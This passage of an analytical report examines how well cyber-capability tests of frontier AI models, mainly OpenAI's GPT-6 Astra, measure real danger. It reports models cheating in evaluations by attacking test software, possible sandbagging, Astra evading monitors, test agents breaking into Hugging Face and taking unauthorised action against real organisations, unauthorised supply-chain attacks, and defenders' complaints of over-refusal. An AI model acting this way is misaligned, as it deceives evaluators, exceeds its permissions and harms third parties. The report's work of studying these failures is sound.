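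Governments could also measure how well organisations can recover before a real emergency. A hospital group, a power company and their shared contractors could each rebuild a sample of wiped machines in the same week, without using email or their normal login system. The exercise would show whether several organisations were counting on the same people. An inventory of shared software and suppliers would show which combinations to test. Governments could also repeat the New York Fed's calculation for a technology supplier whose failure would stop payments at dozens of banks at once.

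The most useful measurement for worms would be how far one spreads through a well-run modern network before security tools stop it. Researchers could test this on isolated networks with harmless programs. If the test program reached only 1% of machines, a repeat of NotPetya would be unlikely at organisations with such tools, however good AI became at writing exploits. A spread of 40% would be close to the highest that Lloyd's considered feasible inside a company. GovAI could then repeat its survey with more experts, the newest models and a separate estimate of how many people would be willing to release a worm.

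## Whether capability tests measure the danger

Before releasing a model, AI developers mostly test what it can do by itself. These tests cover the first of the five steps from a model's skill to a failed service, and part of the third, the supply of new flaws. Developers rarely measure how far a worm would spread or how quickly a hospital could rebuild its computers.

### What each kind of test covers

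The table runs from the least realistic kind of test to the most realistic.

| Kind of test | The task | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answer questions about security, often multiple-choice | Whether the model knows what an attacker would need to know |
| Puzzle contests | Break into a small program built for the purpose | Basic hacking skill |
| Known flaws | Write an exploit for a flaw that somebody has already repaired | How fast attackers could use n-days |
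| New flaws | Find and exploit a flaw in current software | The supply of zero-days |
| Cyber ranges | Attack a simulated network from start to finish | What an attacker could do after getting in |
| Trials with people | Attempt an attack with or without the model | Uplift |

Knowledge tests are easy to run, but a model can describe an attack correctly and still be unable to carry it out. In capture the flag, the usual puzzle contest, the model has to retrieve a hidden string of text. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these contests specify exactly what to find. Real attackers often have to search without knowing whether there is any way in.

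Tests on known flaws differ in how they award points. ExploitBench has 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the attacker's choice, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress. Partial credit gives an earlier warning, because a model can improve at most of the steps long before it completes an exploit.

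A newer test, SRE-Bench, covers reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. It uses 19 privately written programs, so models should not have seen them in training. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra fully solved 99.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68.7%. The result suggests that keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to, but the test programs are probably much simpler than a commercial operating system.

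Trials with people are the only kind of test that measures uplift directly, and they are rare. The Frontier Model Forum describes how to run them but gives no results, and OpenAI's published evidence on Astra's cyber skills doesn't include such a trial. None of the six kinds of test measures whether operators would install a fix in time or how long a service would be down.

### Why a score can be too high

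A test's answers may be in a model's training data, and OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. Recalling published flaws would still help someone attack a browser that hadn't been updated, but it is poor evidence of skill with new flaws.

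Models also take shortcuts that the rules forbid, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute checked had tried this. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If every attempt at the higher rate succeeded and nobody noticed, a model that could solve 30% of tasks without cheating might appear to solve 44%. AISI reads the records of its tests by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

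Cyber ranges such as AISI's The Last Ones are easier to attack than real networks because nobody defends them. Suppose a model always finishes a 32-step attack on an undefended network, but on a real one each step has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that stops the attack. The model would then finish 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

Counts of new flaws can mislead because the flaws differ so much in importance. One of the zero-days that Astra found in Irregular's tests let it run commands on a database server. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Only the first would be much use to someone attacking a hospital.

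Even the developer's headline number may be unclear. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* also cites a TechCrunch account of 948 "potential issues", a much weaker claim. To judge how much these flaws matter, outsiders would need to know how many of them an attacker could reach over a network and how many machines use the affected parts of Linux.

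### Why a score can be too low

Testers can also miss a skill the model has. AISI found that letting models use more computing power changes both their measured skill and the apparent speed of progress. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack in any one run. Testers who run it three times have a 14% chance of seeing it succeed, but an attacker who runs it 100 times is almost certain to succeed.

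A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, however skilled it is, so AISI asks developers for permission to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A model might also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly in tests. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could do this without the monitors noticing. There is no sign that Astra did so in its cyber tests, where it scored very well. The possibility matters more for a model that scores just below a threshold.

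Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test and another called CVE-Bench because its models had become too good at them. Once two models both score 100%, the test can't show which is better. Replacing a test takes months, and the new one may also soon become too easy, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

A high score on new flaws in real software is good evidence of skill if someone has checked how the model achieved it. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, especially if the testers gave the model little time.

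### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI said it moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access, strengthened protection of the model's parameters, and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules.

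Acting before the evidence was conclusive made sense. Let p be the chance that a model really is Critical, H the expected harm that precautions would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the precautions. They are worth taking if

p × H > C

With invented figures of $2 billion for H and $100 million for C, any chance above 5% would be enough.

OpenAI then ran longer tests on widely used, well-protected software. Its experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In less than 12 hours, it also found new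 flaws in an operating system and wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. The definition of Critical requires working zero-day exploits in "many" well-protected critical systems, but OpenAI gave detailed results for one browser and one operating system. Irregular found zero-days in other products but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular may have chosen harder targets, and it tested Astra without public internet access, which could explain part of the difference.

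The rating therefore relied on judgement, not just the definition. OpenAI gives a score that it would treat as a warning for each of its tests for Critical biological skills, but none for its cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept Astra at High. If the rating was wrong, it was too cautious, and Astra's later success in AISI's hardest range makes the rating more plausible.

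The episode delayed Astra's release. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

### Two ways to restrict access

OpenAI made Astra widely available but withheld much of its cyber skill. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved defenders, it completed 92%. Daybreak Blue also raised the completion rate for red-teaming requests, in which defenders attack their own systems to test their security, from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed 3.5% of a wider set of cyber requests. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security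 work.

This approach depends on the model and its filters recognising harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 83%. But these prompts were unusually hard, and OpenAI has separate filters in addition to the model's own refusals. Four outside companies tested the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI's own searches found some that it then had to fix. Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts, which OpenAI takes into account in its plans.

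In April, Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview, giving the whole model only to selected partners. It therefore did not have to rely as heavily on filters to keep out strangers, but everyone else also went without the model's help with ordinary work. Amit Jaju of the consultancy Ankura, quoted by longform.social, said that Anthropic first shared the model with selected US technology companies, while OpenAI offered European authorities early access to one of its models. Under Anthropic's approach, a government or software maker outside the chosen group has to rely on the partners to find and report flaws in its systems.

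One company's restrictions also work only until another company catches up. Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* argues that this result makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful, because a second model with the same dangerous skill doesn't make the first any safer.

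OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. It offered the model first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set.

### How much time a warning can buy

The main argument for testing before release is that defenders can use the time to fix flaws before attackers get the same skill. The PHP fix took 71 days, and organisations take a median of 43 days to repair KEV-listed flaws. If another flaw took as long at both stages, half of the affected organisations would have repaired it after 114 days. If the number still exposed kept halving every 43 days, 90% would have repaired it after about 214 days, or seven months.

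AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, which is about the same length of time. A restriction lasting that long could therefore protect many organisations, but only if defenders started searching at once and software makers weren't already overwhelmed. It would do little for a factory controller that nobody will ever update. The partners' work on Firefox shows that some defenders use the time well. Without a test before release, Anthropic would have had no good reason to give them a head start.

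### Developers who grade themselves

OpenAI wrote its own thresholds, chose most of the tests, judged the results and decided its safeguards were good enough. It can also profit from an alarming result. Three days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI expanded Daybreak and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued that defenders had little time left to prepare and that the company's models were the answer.

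Companies can also have an incentive to understate how dangerous their models are. A Critical rating made OpenAI delay parts of Astra's development and pay for more security, so a company in a close race might prefer the lower rating of High. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the company would lose more from delays than it would gain from sales to defenders. Either way, outsiders have reason to want evidence that doesn't come from the company.

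Some of that evidence exists. Mozilla judged the severity of the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped find, and Irregular and AISI ran their own tests of Astra. But Irregular worked with OpenAI and depended on it for access before release. IBTimes Australia noted in November that outsiders had verified little of what OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Cyber.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to warn of. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested in ExploitGym. In July, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and had switched the filters off to measure the models' underlying skill. Testers can prevent such accidents by isolating the model, but they then learn less about what it could do outside the test.

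### Defenders without access

Many defenders find that the leading models often refuse their requests, according to Axios. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, the restrictions mostly affect legitimate users.

The complaint has more force for some defenders than for others. A small clinic relies on its supplier, rather than its own staff, to find and fix software flaws, so it can benefit from a restricted model if the supplier has access. Independent researchers lose more, because they may lack an employer who can vouch for them. They are also the most likely to examine products that large companies ignore.

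Open-weight models were much weaker than the best closed models at writing exploits in mid-2026, so the attackers' advantage was smaller than the complaint suggests. That advantage will grow if open-weight models catch up while defenders still face the same limits. OpenAI says it plans to widen access, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Much of that may be discounts on OpenAI's own products, so the amount is a poor guide to how many flaws organisations will repair.

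### What skill leaves out

OpenAI worries about three catastrophes: a worm in widely used software, an attack on industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Its published cyber tests of Astra cover browsers, operating systems, databases and other software. OpenAI doesn't describe any of the tests as an attack on a working industrial plant or a payment network. The results are therefore much better evidence that Astra can write exploits than that it could cause any of these catastrophes.

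Rodriguez and colleagues raised a related objection in 2025, that a defender can't tell from a high score in reverse engineering whether to spend money on hiding code, responding to break-ins or something else. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that developers have not settled how test results translate into risk, or how much evidence they need to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

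A developer can reasonably argue that it has to decide before it has better evidence. Data on real attacks arrive only after attackers have the model, and nobody can recall an open-weight release. A test of skill can therefore justify a temporary restriction even if it can't predict the damage. But the argument gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts, because the developer has had more time to collect evidence on who asks the model for help finding vulnerabilities, how many flaws defenders have fixed and whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

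### Better evidence from outside

OpenAI and AISI got different results when they tested whether Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks. OpenAI placed tempting targets around a simulated ExploitGym test to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the tests were different, but a developer that relied only on its own test would have missed the problem.

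AISI published that result 25 days after Astra's release. Outside testers would have more influence on a release if they had guaranteed access beforehand, chose their own targets and could publish without the developer's approval. They could also keep a set of recent flaws secret and write down in advance how many successes would count as "many". To reduce the risk of underestimating a model, they could report how its success rate changes with more time and money.

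Measures of resilience would show what the results mean for defenders. The UK's science department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have started trying advanced models in government cyber defence because simulated tests give only a limited understanding of real use (DSIT and NCSC, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026). Developers could add to this by tracking a sample of the flaws found before a model's release, recording when the software's maker published a fix for each and what share of machines still lacked it one, three and six months later.

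Those records could help a developer set the length and scope of a restriction. If browser fixes reached 95% of users within two weeks, while fixes for factory controllers reached only 20% of plants in six months, the developer could allow more people to use the model on browsers and keep the limits on controllers. If the share of repaired controllers stopped rising, waiting longer would not help, and operators would have to disconnect or replace the unrepaired ones.
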